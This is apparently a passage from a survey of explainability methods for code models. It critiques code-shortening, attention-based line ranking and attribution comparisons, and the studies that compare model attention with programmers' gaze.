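Identifiers matter about 15 times as much as symbols, relative to their share of the tokens. This partly agrees with CodeBERT's attention, since Zhang and colleagues found that signatures have the highest average weight of any statement type. But they also found high weights on closing braces and semicolons, which the models evidently don't need.

DietCode and SlimCode both retrain CodeBERT on shortened code, and a model that never sees a semicolon can learn to manage without it. High accuracy after shortening therefore shows that the remaining code is sufficient for the task, but the original CodeBERT, trained on complete programs, may still use the code that was left out, including symbols.

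SlimCode is also less independent of the models than its inventors claim. They ordered its categories using results from CodeBERT and CodeT5, then tested that order with the same models on the same two tasks.

#### Shortened code and GPT-4

GPT-4 is a more independent test because Wang and colleagues couldn't retrain it. They gave it 400 functions with descriptions, half of which matched, and asked whether each pair belonged together. GPT-4 was right 85% of the time with complete functions. Its accuracy fell to 65% when DietCode removed 10% of the tokens, and to 56% when DietCode removed half, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the same proportions at random gave 74% and 63%. DietCode did worse than random removal at all five levels tested, both on this task and in summarisation.

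GPT-4's attention weights are private, so the scores that DietCode used can't have come from it. Even between CodeBERT and CodeT5, the lists of the 1,000 highest-weighted tokens have a Spearman correlation of only 0.43. Attention in one model may therefore be a poor guide to which tokens another model relies on.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is instead that DietCode removes whole statements, which GPT-4 can't reconstruct, whereas SlimCode mostly removes symbols, which GPT-4 can fill in. If so, the problem is the size of the deleted pieces rather than the attention scores. SlimCode's own results are erratic, at 71% with a fifth of the tokens removed and 87% with half removed. With 400 pairs, this difference is too large to be chance, and the paper gives no convincing reason for it.

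### Deleting code while the prediction stays the same

Rabin and colleagues' method, SIVAND, does not require retraining the model. It is the method used in the introduction's example to reduce an Android function to little more than `s.onCreate()`. SIVAND adapts delta debugging, which programmers use to find the smallest input that still makes a program fail. It looks for a small program for which the model still makes the same prediction.

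SIVAND splits the code into parts and tries each part alone, then the code with one part removed at a time. If one version keeps the prediction, SIVAND continues with that version. If none does, it splits the code into twice as many parts, down to single tokens. It stops when deleting any single token would change the prediction.

Take the function body `int c = count; return c;`, which has eight tokens. Suppose a model names this function `getCount` whenever it sees both `count` and `return`, and accepts code that doesn't compile. The search goes as follows:

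| Current code | Parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `int c = count ; return c ;` | 2 | Neither half is enough |
| `int c = count ; return c ;` | 4 | Deleting `int c` works |
| `= count ; return c ;` | 3 | Deleting `c ;` works |
| `= count ; return` | 2 | Neither half is enough |
| `= count ; return` | 4 | Deleting `=` works |
| `count ; return` | 3 | Deleting `;` works |
| `count return` | 2 | Neither token is enough, so the search stops |

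Unlike the single deletions in AutoFocus, this procedure deletes statements one after another, so it can show that one of two interchangeable statements has to stay. But the result depends on the order of deletion, and other small programs might also preserve the prediction.

Rabin and colleagues tested four models on two tasks. code2vec and its relative code2seq, which writes a name word by word, had to name Java methods. A recurrent network and a transformer had to find places where a Python function uses the wrong variable. For predictions that were correct to begin with, the averages were:

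| Model | Deleted tokens | Overlap with attention |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 62% | 64% |
| code2seq | 61% | 73% |
| Recurrent network | 94% | Not measured |
| Transformer | 89% | 86% |

The percentages for the last two models count only the tokens that SIVAND was allowed to delete. It had to keep the variable names because these models answer by pointing to them. For the first two models, it had to keep the code syntactically valid, which also limited how much it could delete. The models needed about as little code for wrong predictions as for correct ones. Averaged over all models, SIVAND removed 65% of the code when the prediction was wrong and 63% when it was correct.

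#### Enough code is not the same as the code that was used

Another of their examples shows that a surviving fragment doesn't prove which parts of the complete program the model used. code2vec correctly names a short Java method `main`. When SIVAND deletes nodes of the syntax tree, it leaves `void f(String args) {}`, which suggests that the parameter led to the prediction. When it deletes single characters instead, the parameter's name and most of its type disappear, but a call to `Main` remains. code2vec still predicts `main` for both fragments. The complete method contains both clues, and code2vec may have used either or both.

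Unfamiliar input is a problem for SIVAND, as it is for AutoFocus. As SIVAND shortened the Android function, the probability of `onCreate` fell to 0.46, then rose to 0.86 after it deleted more characters. A programmer would not have seen any of those characters as evidence against `onCreate`. The model was probably reacting to the strange text left by the earlier deletions.

#### Attention and the surviving tokens

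To calculate the overlap in the table, Rabin and colleagues compared the tokens left after shortening with an equal number of tokens that had the highest attention scores. If 20 tokens were left and 16 of them were among the 20 with the highest scores, the overlap would be 80%. They call the overlap large, although they also describe the match as poor for code2vec.

Neither description accounts for chance. code2vec keeps about 38% of the tokens on average, so a random selection of the same size would overlap by about 38%. Attention's 64% overlap is clearly higher. However, some tokens survive only because the code must remain valid.

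The transformer's 86% overlap is harder to interpret because its reduced programs consist mostly of variable names, which SIVAND wasn't allowed to delete. The overlap therefore mainly shows that the transformer attends to variable names, which is expected when its task is to find a misused variable. A better test would compare attention only among the tokens SIVAND could have deleted.

### Ranking vulnerable lines with LineVul

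Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022), in *LineVul*, used attention to find vulnerable lines in C and C++ code. They trained CodeBERT on whole functions labelled as safe or vulnerable, so the model never learned which lines were at fault. When it flags a function, LineVul adds up the attention scores of the tokens on each line:

$$s(\ell) = \sum_{t \in \ell} \sum_{m=1}^{12} a_m(t)$$

Here $a_m(t)$ is the attention score of token $t$ in layer $m$. A security analyst then reads the lines from highest score to lowest.

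The data contain 188,636 functions, of which 10,900 are vulnerable. LineVul identified vulnerable functions with an F1 of 0.91. Fu and Tantithamthavorn then took the functions it had correctly flagged and compared attention with five other attribution methods, all applied to the same model:

| Measure | Attention | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a vulnerable line in the top ten | 65% | 52–58% |
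| Harmless lines read before the first vulnerable one (median) | 1 | 3–4 |
| Share of all code read to find 20% of vulnerable lines | 0.75% | 1.06–1.60% |

The other methods include integrated gradients and several related to gradients or Shapley values. Attention outperforms them on every measure, and Fu and Tantithamthavorn recommend it for explaining transformers.

The top-ten result is less impressive than it looks. A vulnerable function has four vulnerable lines on average, and the median share of vulnerable lines is 7%, which would correspond to a function of 57 lines. The probability that ten randomly chosen lines include at least one of the four is

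$$1 - \binom{53}{10} \bigg/ \binom{57}{10} \approx 0.55$$

This figure is rough because functions vary in length, but the other five methods achieve about the same result. About 16% of the vulnerable functions have fewer than ten lines, so any ranking of their lines would succeed.

The median of one harmless line is better evidence. It means that at least half of the functions have a vulnerable line among the top two, compared with about 14% for a random order in the 57-line function, so attention does help find vulnerable lines in this data. Fu and Tantithamthavorn don't report how well a ranking by line length would do. Adding up scores favours long lines, as it favours long statements in AutoFocus, and long lines may be more likely to contain mistakes.

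The third measure depends heavily on the function-level predictions. The analyst first reads the functions with the highest predicted probability of being vulnerable, which is why every attribution method requires reading less than 2% of the code. The ranking of lines within a function explains only the differences between the methods.

### Hierarchical attention and ordinary defects

DeepLineDP, by Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn, applies a similar idea to defects in whole files. *BAFLineDP* (2024) describes it as a hierarchical recurrent network. Such a network pools twice, like the document classifiers that Serrano and Smith tested. One set of attention weights combines tokens into line vectors, and a second combines the line vectors into a file vector. The network predicts whether the file is defective, and DeepLineDP then uses the attention weights to find the suspicious code.

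Token weights sum to 1 within each line, so they average 0.50 in a two-token line and 0.05 in a 20-token line. Ranking tokens by these weights alone would favour those in short lines. Multiplying each token's weight by the weight of its line makes tokens comparable across the file. Adding up these products for a line just gives the line's own weight, because its token weights sum to 1.

Defective lines are hard to find because they are so rare. Wattanakriengkrai, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* that as few as 1% to 3% of a file's lines are defective. A file of 1,000 lines would then have 10 to 30 defective lines, and the file's "defective" label does not identify them for the model.

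*Predicting Line-Level Defects by Capturing Code Contexts with Hierarchical Transformers* (2023) therefore proposes a model for predicting defective lines rather than defective files. If the aim is only to find defects, this makes more sense than hoping that a file-level model will attend to the right lines. It is still unclear which approach works best in general. *An Empirical Study on Line Level Software Defect Prediction* (2026) compares the deep-learning models for this task because nobody had done so systematically.

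### Four attribution methods on the same labelled lines

*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* revisits LineVul's data with a different question. It asks whether detectors flag vulnerable functions because of the vulnerable lines. For each line $\ell$, it compares a relevance score $r_\ell$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a label $g_\ell$ that is 1 for vulnerable lines and 0 for all others. The agreement between them is called detection alignment (DA):

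$$DA = \frac{\sum_\ell \min(r_\ell, g_\ell)}{\sum_\ell \max(r_\ell, g_\ell)}$$

The relevance scores come from first-layer attention, last-layer attention, integrated gradients, or AttnLRP, which passes the model's output score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it. For three detectors trained on LineVul's data, the results were:

| Detector | F1 | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
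|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

The researchers conclude that lines without a vulnerability drive most of the detectors' correct predictions. But DA can be low even when the scores rank the lines perfectly. Suppose a function has 20 lines, one of them vulnerable. If that line scores 1 and all others score 0.3, the DA is only 1/(1 + 19 × 0.3) = 0.15, even though an analyst using the ranking would check the vulnerable line first. If another line scores 1 and the vulnerable line scores 0.3 like the rest, the DA is 0.04. Values around 0.1 are therefore compatible with LineVul's results. The researchers don't report the DA that random scores would achieve.

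The printed formula for attention scores also contains an error. It adds up the attention each token gives, and that total is the same for every token, so a line's score would depend only on its number of tokens. The researchers probably added up the attention that tokens receive, since the first and last layers would otherwise have given identical results. They also state that LineVul uses only the first layer, whereas Fu and Tantithamthavorn describe adding up all 12.

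#### Alignment in detectors that barely work

The evaluation also includes detectors trained on Devign, a different collection of C and C++ functions, and tested on LineVul's data. Their F1 scores are 0.10 to 0.13, while a detector that flagged every function would score 0.10, because about 5% of the test functions are vulnerable. Yet the first-layer attention of the Devign-trained detectors has a DA of 0.118 to 0.134, as high as for the detectors in the table.

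The comparison slightly disadvantages good detectors that miss some vulnerable functions, because each missed function counts as a DA of 0. Even so, attention seems to match the labelled lines about equally well whether or not the model can recognise vulnerabilities. The match may come from something simpler, such as line length or the kinds of token that CodeBERT and CodeT5 attend to in any program.

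First-layer attention has the highest DA for all three detectors in the table, which agrees with its lead in Fu and Tantithamthavorn's comparison. The 2025 evaluation treats AttnLRP and integrated gradients as more reliable guides to what the model used. If that is right, attention leads in plausibility, meaning that it highlights expert-labelled lines more often than the model relies on them.

#### Right about the function, wrong about the line

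In one example, a C function copies a name into memory with `strcpy`, which can cause an overflow if the name is longer than the space reserved for it. The label marks the `strcpy` line as faulty. A CodeBERT detector trained on Devign correctly flags the function, but its first-layer attention is highest on other lines, including one that calls `memcpy`. Among the 10,018 vulnerable functions in Devign, 766 contain `memcpy` and only 36 contain `strcpy`. The researchers suggest that the detector learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities.

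This is a reasonable guess, but the counts don't include safe functions, where `memcpy` may be just as common. The researchers' evidence that the detector relied on that line is the line's attention score. They didn't replace `memcpy` with a harmless call to see whether the detector's output would change.

A detector's attention can also differ from the label for a good reason. Whether `strcpy` overflows depends on how much memory another line reserved. A detector that based its prediction on the actual bug would have to use both lines, and DA would count its attention on the line that reserves the memory as an error.

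## Model attention compared with programmers' attention

Researchers can judge whether an attention map is plausible by comparing it with expert labels of faulty lines or with the attention of programmers who work on the same code. Itoh and colleagues compared a map with the gaze of a single student, and later studies have recorded up to 91 people.

### Recording human attention

An eye tracker measures where a person's gaze rests on the screen. In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) placed one below the monitor to record developers reading code in an ordinary editor. They couldn't tell which characters a developer took in each time the gaze rested, so they gave equal credit to everything within four columns and one line of that point. If a developer looks at the `>` in `a[j] > a[j + 1]`, the `[j]` on its left and the `a[j` on its right get the same credit, and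 so do parts of the lines above and below. A gaze map therefore can't separate an operator from its neighbours. Gaze data are also complex and costly to collect, according to *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

A cheaper method blurs the code and reveals only the tokens near the cursor. For *Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (2023), Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel built an editor that reveals three tokens on either side of the cursor, never more than one line, and blurs everything again after three seconds of inactivity. A token's score is the share of the session during which it was visible.

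To check this recording, Huber and colleagues asked ten people questions that they could answer only by studying a known part of a program. The programs averaged 47 lines, and the relevant part was typically two lines long. That part received 69.3% of the recorded attention, compared with about 4% expected by chance, so the method locates attention well at the level of lines. The check doesn't show whether the method can tell neighbouring tokens apart.

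Paltenghi and colleagues object that blurring forces people to read unnaturally. Someone who sees seven tokens at a time can't take in a whole loop at a glance. Huber and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which unblurring and eye tracking gave similar results.

The third method is to ask people to mark the important words. This records what they consider important, which may differ from where they look.

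### Naming methods

Pradel and Paltenghi used an unblurring interface to record 91 participants as they named Java methods. They collected 1,508 records for 250 methods, about six per method. They compared these records with two models, the convolutional network of Allamanis and colleagues and a transformer. Both have ordinary attention weights and separate copy weights. The Spearman correlations between human and model attention were:

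| Weights | All methods | Methods the model named well |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ordinary | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Convolutional network, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, ordinary | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The second column covers predictions with an F1 of at least 0.5.

The transformer's ordinary attention weights tend to be highest on tokens that people skip. Pradel and Paltenghi say that the model "wastes" attention on understanding syntax, but attention to brackets may be useful to it. A transformer that reads plain text has to work out the program's structure from brackets, whereas a person can see it from the indentation.

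Pradel and Paltenghi take the high correlations for copy weights as support for copy attention. The match makes sense, since a person naming a method also looks for words to reuse. But some of it could come from a general preference for names over punctuation. Suppose a snippet contains four names and four punctuation marks. A programmer looks longest at two of the names, then at a bracket, then at the other two names, and least at the remaining punctuation. A map that gives all names the same score and all punctuation zero has a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with this programmer's attention, although it doesn't show which name matters.

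Human and model attention agree more on methods that the models named well, and Pradel and Paltenghi conclude that researchers should build models that mimic human attention. The difficulty of the methods could also explain this pattern. If a method's body is `return count;`, people and models will both focus on `count`, and both will probably suggest `getCount`. Agreement and accuracy would then both be higher on easy methods, without either causing the other.

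*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) looked for a similar match in code summarisation, but scored the tokens with SHAP, a perturbation method based on Shapley values. It found no statistically significant relationship between these scores and programmers' gaze. This is a reason not to generalise from copy weights, though it doesn't prove that no relationship exists. Programmers' gaze could match copy weights well but SHAP scores poorly, because a copy weight shows which token the model is likely to copy, while SHAP estimates how much each token influenced the output.

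### Repairing bugs

Huber and colleagues recorded 27 developers in 98 sessions as they fixed 16 short Java programs. Each program had a bug in a single line, which the editor highlighted. They compared the developers with two repair models: SequenceR, a recurrent network that writes a new version of the line, and Recoder, a transformer that edits the syntax tree. The average Spearman correlations were:

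| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two developers | 0.56 |
| Developer and Recoder | 0.44 |
| Developer and SequenceR | 0.35 |
| Recoder and SequenceR | 0.27 |

These averages are probably too high, because Huber and colleagues discarded every pair whose correlation wasn't statistically significant. In a program of 100 tokens, this removes all correlations between about −0.20 and 0.20. If five pairs had correlations of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.45, the true average would be 0.22, but the reported one would be 0.40. The filter raises low averages most, so the real gap between models and people may be larger than the gap in the table.

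A model could also exceed the correlation of 0.56 between developers. If each developer's attention consists of a pattern common to all developers plus random individual variation, then two developers who correlate at 0.56 each correlate with the common pattern at $\sqrt{0.56} \approx 0.75$. A model that matched the common pattern perfectly would therefore correlate with individual developers at about 0.75.

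SequenceR puts 67.1% of its attention on the buggy line and Recoder 12.7%, while the developers spent 36.8% of their time there. However, the developers' time includes editing, which has no counterpart in the models' attention weights. The developers mostly read during the first three quarters of a session and edited in the last quarter, when their attention to the buggy line rose sharply.

The developers also gave operators more than an equal share of attention, but the models didn't. Huber and colleagues call this a possible blind spot and suggest training models to give more weight to such tokens. They could test whether operators matter to the models by replacing a `<` with `<=` outside the buggy line and checking whether the models' proposed fix changes.

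Huber and colleagues suggest that closer agreement with developers may indicate a more effective repair model, since Recoder agrees with them more and did better than SequenceR in earlier work. In their own test, however, SequenceR fixed six of the 16 bugs and Recoder five. Each bug was fixed by at least one developer.

### Follow-up attention

Total looking time doesn't show the order in which people read, so Paltenghi and colleagues asked whether attention weights can predict where a developer looks next. They recorded 25 developers in 92 sessions. The developers answered questions about programs in Python, C++ and C#, such as what would happen without a certain function call. The researchers gave three language models the same files and questions.

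When order was ignored, CodeGen's attention had a Spearman correlation of 0.22 with the developers' attention. The correlation was 0.20 for InCoder and 0.04 for GPT-J, which was trained mainly on ordinary text.

To predict the next place a developer looks, Paltenghi and colleagues devised follow-up attention, which links two tokens if the same later tokens attend to one of them in one layer and to the other in the next layer. For each layer $z$, they add up the weights of all heads. The vector $f_i^{(z)}$ then lists how much attention token $i$ receives from each later token. The follow-up attention from token $i$ to token $j$ in a model with $L$ layers is

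$$F_{i \to j} = \sum_{z=1}^{L-1} \cos\left(f_i^{(z)},\, f_j^{(z+1)}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 if two vectors have the same proportions and 0 if they have no observers in common. (One sentence in the paper puts the two layers the other way round.)

As an example, take three tokens from the bubble sort method and three tokens near its end, which serve as observers. The numbers are invented:

| Token and layer | Attention from the three observers | Cosine with `>` |
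|---|---|---|
| `>`, layer 1 | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | |
| `t`, layer 2 | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.98 |
| `i`, layer 2 | (0.1, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.36 |

Follow-up attention therefore predicts that a developer looking at `>` is more likely to look at `t` next than at `i`. The cosine does not depend on the length of the vectors, so two tokens that receive hardly any attention can still be strongly linked.

To compare the model with people, Paltenghi and colleagues computed how strongly each developer's gaze connected one token to another. A connection is stronger if the developer looks at the second token soon after the first and for longer. They corrected for the tendency to look at nearby code, then added up the connections to all tokens on a line.

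Follow-up attention reached a Spearman correlation of 0.49 with the developers' connections. On average, about 1.4 of its three highest-ranked lines (47%) were also among the developer's top three. The abstract overstates this result as 47% accuracy in predicting the next line.

Predictions based on another developer's session had an overlap of only 42.3%. But a single session is a noisy predictor, and a typical combination of program and question had just three readers. A prediction that averaged many developers might have beaten the model. By the other measure, developers agreed with each other more than with the model, at 0.56 compared with 0.49.

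Follow-up attention works well even when it uses only the first layers of CodeGen. Paltenghi and colleagues suggest that the tokens' starting vectors alone may contain much of the useful information. If so, the links between tokens may mostly show which tokens are similar, and little about how CodeGen answers a question. An editor could still use them to suggest which line to read next, since a suggestion can be helpful without explaining how the model works.

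### Words marked in task descriptions

The largest comparison of scoring methods is *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers When Generating Code?* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tested twelve methods and six models on 1,138 Python tasks. The models wrote code from English descriptions, so the maps colour words in those descriptions instead of source code.

Two of the researchers marked the words they considered important. After a first round, they agreed to mark data types, operations, conditions and properties such as "largest". A third researcher checked some of the tasks. The first two researchers' labels were fairly consistent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 to 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the labels follow a rule that a few people agreed on, and other programmers might mark different words.

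For each method, Kou and colleagues compared the marked words with the 5, 10 or 20 highest-scoring ones and calculated F1. These are averages for five models, without GPT-4, whose attention weights and gradients are private:

| Source of the scores | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| Gradient methods (four) | 37.5–38.3% | 46.0–47.9% | 48.0–49.2% |
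| Self-attention (six) | 24.4–33.2% | 39.8–47.2% | 50.3–51.4% |
| Random words | 19% | 27% | 35% |
| Perfect choice | 83% | 82% | 52% |

The last two rows are calculated for a description of 30 words with 7 marked, which is close to the average in the data. They show why the gap between the methods almost disappears at 20 words. When only 7 words are marked, a method that highlights 20 can't score much above 52%, however well it ranks them. The similar scores at 20 therefore don't show that self-attention ranks words as well as BERT masking does.

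Kou and colleagues conclude that perturbation methods agree best with programmers overall. BERT masking does, but SHAP, also a perturbation method, agrees with them less than all four gradient methods do at 5 and 10 words.

BERT masking replaces a word with BERT's top prediction for that position. The code model then writes the program again, and the word's score depends on how much the program changes. If BERT predicts the original word, the description stays the same and the word should get a low score. BERT can usually predict "the" or "of", which programmers don't mark, more easily than "largest". Some of the agreement with programmers could therefore come from BERT rather than the code model. Consistent with this, the five models' top-5 scores differ by less than three points with BERT masking, but by almost 37 points with last-layer attention from the writing stage.

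Kou and colleagues calculated three self-attention scores and two gradient scores at both the reading and the writing stage. In all five cases, average scores from the writing stage agree with the marked words at least as well as those from the reading stage. At five words, agreement for self-attention from all layers is 24.4% at the reading stage and 33.2% at the writing stage. Part of this difference may come from the causal mask, which raises the reading-stage totals for early words.

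### Explaining errors with attention

Kou and colleagues judged by hand whether the BERT masking scores could explain the errors in 211 incorrect programs, 172 by CodeGen and 39 by GPT-4. They found an explanation for 57 programs (27%). The rate was 31% for CodeGen but only 8% (three programs) for GPT-4.

| Explanation | Programs |
|---|---|
| Low score on a condition | 6 |
| Low score on a descriptive word | 13 |
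| Low score on an operation | 6 |
| Low score on a data type | 7 |
| High score on the right word, wrong meaning in the code | 25 |

The last and largest category contains errors that the scores alone wouldn't reveal. For example, when a task asked for the nth Bell number, CodeGen wrote a function that computes factorials, even though the word "bell" correctly had one of the highest scores. Without this category, the scores explain 32 errors, or 15%.

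Even these 32 need a comparison with correct programs. With BERT masking, CodeGen's ten highest-scoring words omit about 31% of the marked words on average. If correct programs have as many omitted words as incorrect ones, an omitted word is poor evidence of an error.

The scores also add little information beyond the error itself. In one task, the function should match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but CodeGen's version requires at least one "b". The phrase "followed by zero or more" had low scores, so replacing its words changed the program little. If a program leaves out a condition, rewording that condition will often not change the program. A developer can use the scores to find which phrase to make clearer, but not to learn why the model ignored it.

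### Which maps people prefer

Kou and colleagues showed 22 students eight task descriptions with programs that CodeGen had written for them. Each description appeared with three maps, and each map highlighted ten words. The students didn't know which method had produced which map. They rated the maps from 1 to 7:

| Source of the map | Matches my attention | I want to see this |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.13 | 5.04 |
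| Input times gradient | 4.59 | 4.56 |
| Self-attention | 3.62 | 3.48 |

The students also thought SHAP best explained why the program was right or wrong. On average, they rated it 0.59 points higher than input times gradient and 1.26 points higher than self-attention.

The paper is inconsistent about which version of self-attention the students saw. The study design describes maps from the last layer only, but the results refer to all layers. The difference matters because, across all 1,138 tasks, CodeGen's last-layer attention has an F1 of 45.2% with the marked words at ten highlights, compared with 39.3% for attention from all layers and 41.1% for SHAP. If the students saw last-layer attention, they gave the lowest rating to a method that agrees with the marked words better than SHAP, their favourite, does.

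The ratings for input times gradient also conflict with the marked words. The method's F1 is 49.2%, well above SHAP's, but the students felt that SHAP matched their own attention better. The eight tasks may not have been typical, or people may judge a finished map differently from how they mark words themselves. Either way, a method's plausibility depends on how researchers measure it. BERT masking, which agreed best with the marked words, wasn't part of the user study.

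After seeing the maps, 14 of the 22 students still said they didn't trust the model. Some wanted to know which words of the description had led to which parts of the program. A single map for the whole program can't show this, but separate scores for each generated token could.

### Whether disagreement means bad reasoning

Kou and colleagues conclude from the low agreement that language models don't reason about programming tasks as programmers do. They also argue that aligning the models' attention with people's could improve the models. Their own data don't support a simple link between agreement and ability. The scores in this table are F1 at five words:

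| Model | Tasks solved | BERT masking | SHAP | Attention, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot | 3.6% | 46.9% | 30.2% | 48.9% |
| PolyCoder | 5.6% | 45.0% | 31.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-J | 11.6% | 45.2% | 30.3% | 12.0% |
| InCoder | 15.2% | 44.3% | 30.9% | 37.5% |
| CodeGen | 23.7% | 47.1% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 30.0% | 31.7% | Not available |

CodeParrot solves the fewest tasks but has by far the highest agreement with programmers when the scores come from attention. GPT-4 solves the most tasks, and its agreement with programmers is the lowest when the scores come from BERT masking but the highest, by a small margin, when they come from SHAP. Whether GPT-4's attention resembles programmers' attention would therefore depend on the scoring method.

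Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed a different reasoning strategy. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 can often work out a replaced word from the rest of the description. Replacing an important word would then change the program GPT-4 writes very little, so BERT masking would give that word a low score. Single deletions have the same redundancy problem.

In the eye-tracking study, GPT-J's attention agreed with developers' attention much less than CodeGen's did (0.04 compared with 0.22), but GPT-J was at least partly correct on almost as many questions (36.3% compared with 39.3%). Paltenghi and colleagues also compared agreement when a developer and a model were both right with agreement when both were wrong. Agreement was higher for InCoder when both were right, but they found no significant difference for CodeGen or GPT-J.

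Low agreement between a model's map and programmers' attention can have at least three causes: the model relies on irrelevant tokens, it solves the task in a different but valid way, or the scores don't reflect what it relies on. Comparing the two can't distinguish these causes. A deletion test can help check whether the scores reflect what the model relies on, and changing the supposedly irrelevant tokens can help check whether the model relies on them. If renaming a variable changes a model's answer about what a function does, the model has a problem, even if its map closely matches where programmers look.

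Kou and colleagues also recommend BERT masking to researchers who want to measure a model's attention, on the grounds that its results best match programmers' attention. Matching programmers is a sensible criterion for choosing highlights that look reasonable to readers, but it can hide the faults that a developer wants to find. For example, the quicksort classifier from the introduction depends on the name `pivot`. One scoring method shades `pivot`, and another shades the loop that moves the small elements. Programmers consider the loop important, so a researcher using this criterion would pick the second method and never learn that the classifier relies on the name.

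### Training a model to match human gaze

Some researchers now use gaze data to train models. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, wanted to predict how long programmers look at each word, for purposes such as designing user interfaces. They started with a language model of about 350 million parameters and trained it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + c_1\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + c_2 \left(1 - \frac{\rho + 1}{2}\right)$$

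The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. The second is the mean squared difference between the model's attention to a word and the share of time people spent looking at it. The third depends on $\rho$, the Pearson correlation between the two, and falls from 1 to 0 as $\rho$ rises from −1 to 1. The factors $c_1$ and $c_2$ rescale the gaze terms to the size of the first term and then multiply them by 5, so matching people's gaze strongly influences training.

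The attention comes from seven heads in the last layer. The model's input includes the tokens that people looked at, so the model seems to predict how they divided their time among these tokens more than where they looked.

Su and McMillan report Pearson correlations 64%, 16% and 467% higher than an earlier method's on three eye-tracking datasets. Such percentages can look dramatic when the starting correlation is low. For example, a rise from 0.03 to 0.17 would be a gain of 467%.

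Attention weights don't need to be faithful to the model's other outputs to predict gaze, but they would if someone used the same training to make attention maps easier to understand. Suppose a developer trains the quicksort classifier this way, and the correlation between its map and programmers' gaze rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The loss only measures attention weights in the last layer, so training could lower it by moving attention away from `pivot` while the model still relies on that name. Pruthi and colleagues trained text models that similarly put little attention on words they still used. Renaming `pivot` might lower the probability of "quicksort" by 0.6 both before and after the training. The map would then be more plausible but no more faithful, and the shortcut would be harder to spot.

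Training on gaze could also make a model rely less on `pivot` and more on the loop, which would be a real improvement. To find out which happened, the developer would have to run the same deletion or renaming tests before and after training.

Another approach uses gaze to improve the output and leaves the attention weights alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EyeLayer*, added a small module to language models that write code summaries, and trained it on the gaze of 27 professional developers. From an average of the token vectors, the module predicts up to three regions of the code where a reader would focus. Each region is a bell curve with a centre $\mu_k$, a width $\sigma_k$ and a weight $w_k$:

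$$P(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k\, \frac{e^{-(i-\mu_k)^2 / 2\sigma_k^2}}{\sum_j e^{-(j-\mu_k)^2 / 2\sigma_k^2}}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the predicted human attention to the token at position $i$. The module uses these values to adjust the token vectors in one of the model's middle layers.

EyeLayer raised the BLEU-4 score for all five models, by up to 13.17%, compared with ordinary training on the same summaries. Gaze may therefore contain useful information for summarising code. Training EyeLayer on shuffled gaze data would show how much of the gain comes from the gaze rather than the extra module.

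The better summaries don't show whether the models' attention maps improved. EyeLayer doesn't train the attention weights to match gaze, so the maps may look no more human than before. A map of $P(i)$ would instead show where the module predicts people will look. It would also consist of smooth bumps, so it couldn't make `pivot` dark while leaving the bracket beside it pale.

### Whether maps help programmers

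The preference ratings show which maps people like better, but not whether the maps help them understand code faster or catch more mistakes. *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022) also collected opinions, in this case about a design that would let people select a piece of generated code and see the earlier text that had received the most attention. Participants generally thought this would help them understand the model and change their input to get better results, but the study didn't measure whether it would.

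There doesn't seem to be a controlled experiment showing that attention maps help programmers understand code or catch a model's errors. Such an experiment could divide programmers into four groups who see the same programs and predictions:

- one group sees the model's attention map
- one sees a map with the same scores assigned to random tokens
- one sees a map that shades every identifier equally
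- one sees no map

The researchers should include some wrong predictions and record how often each group notices them. If the identifier map helps programmers as much as the model's map does, they don't need the attention weights. If people accept more wrong predictions with the model's map than without a map, the model's map is harmful, even if they say they like it.
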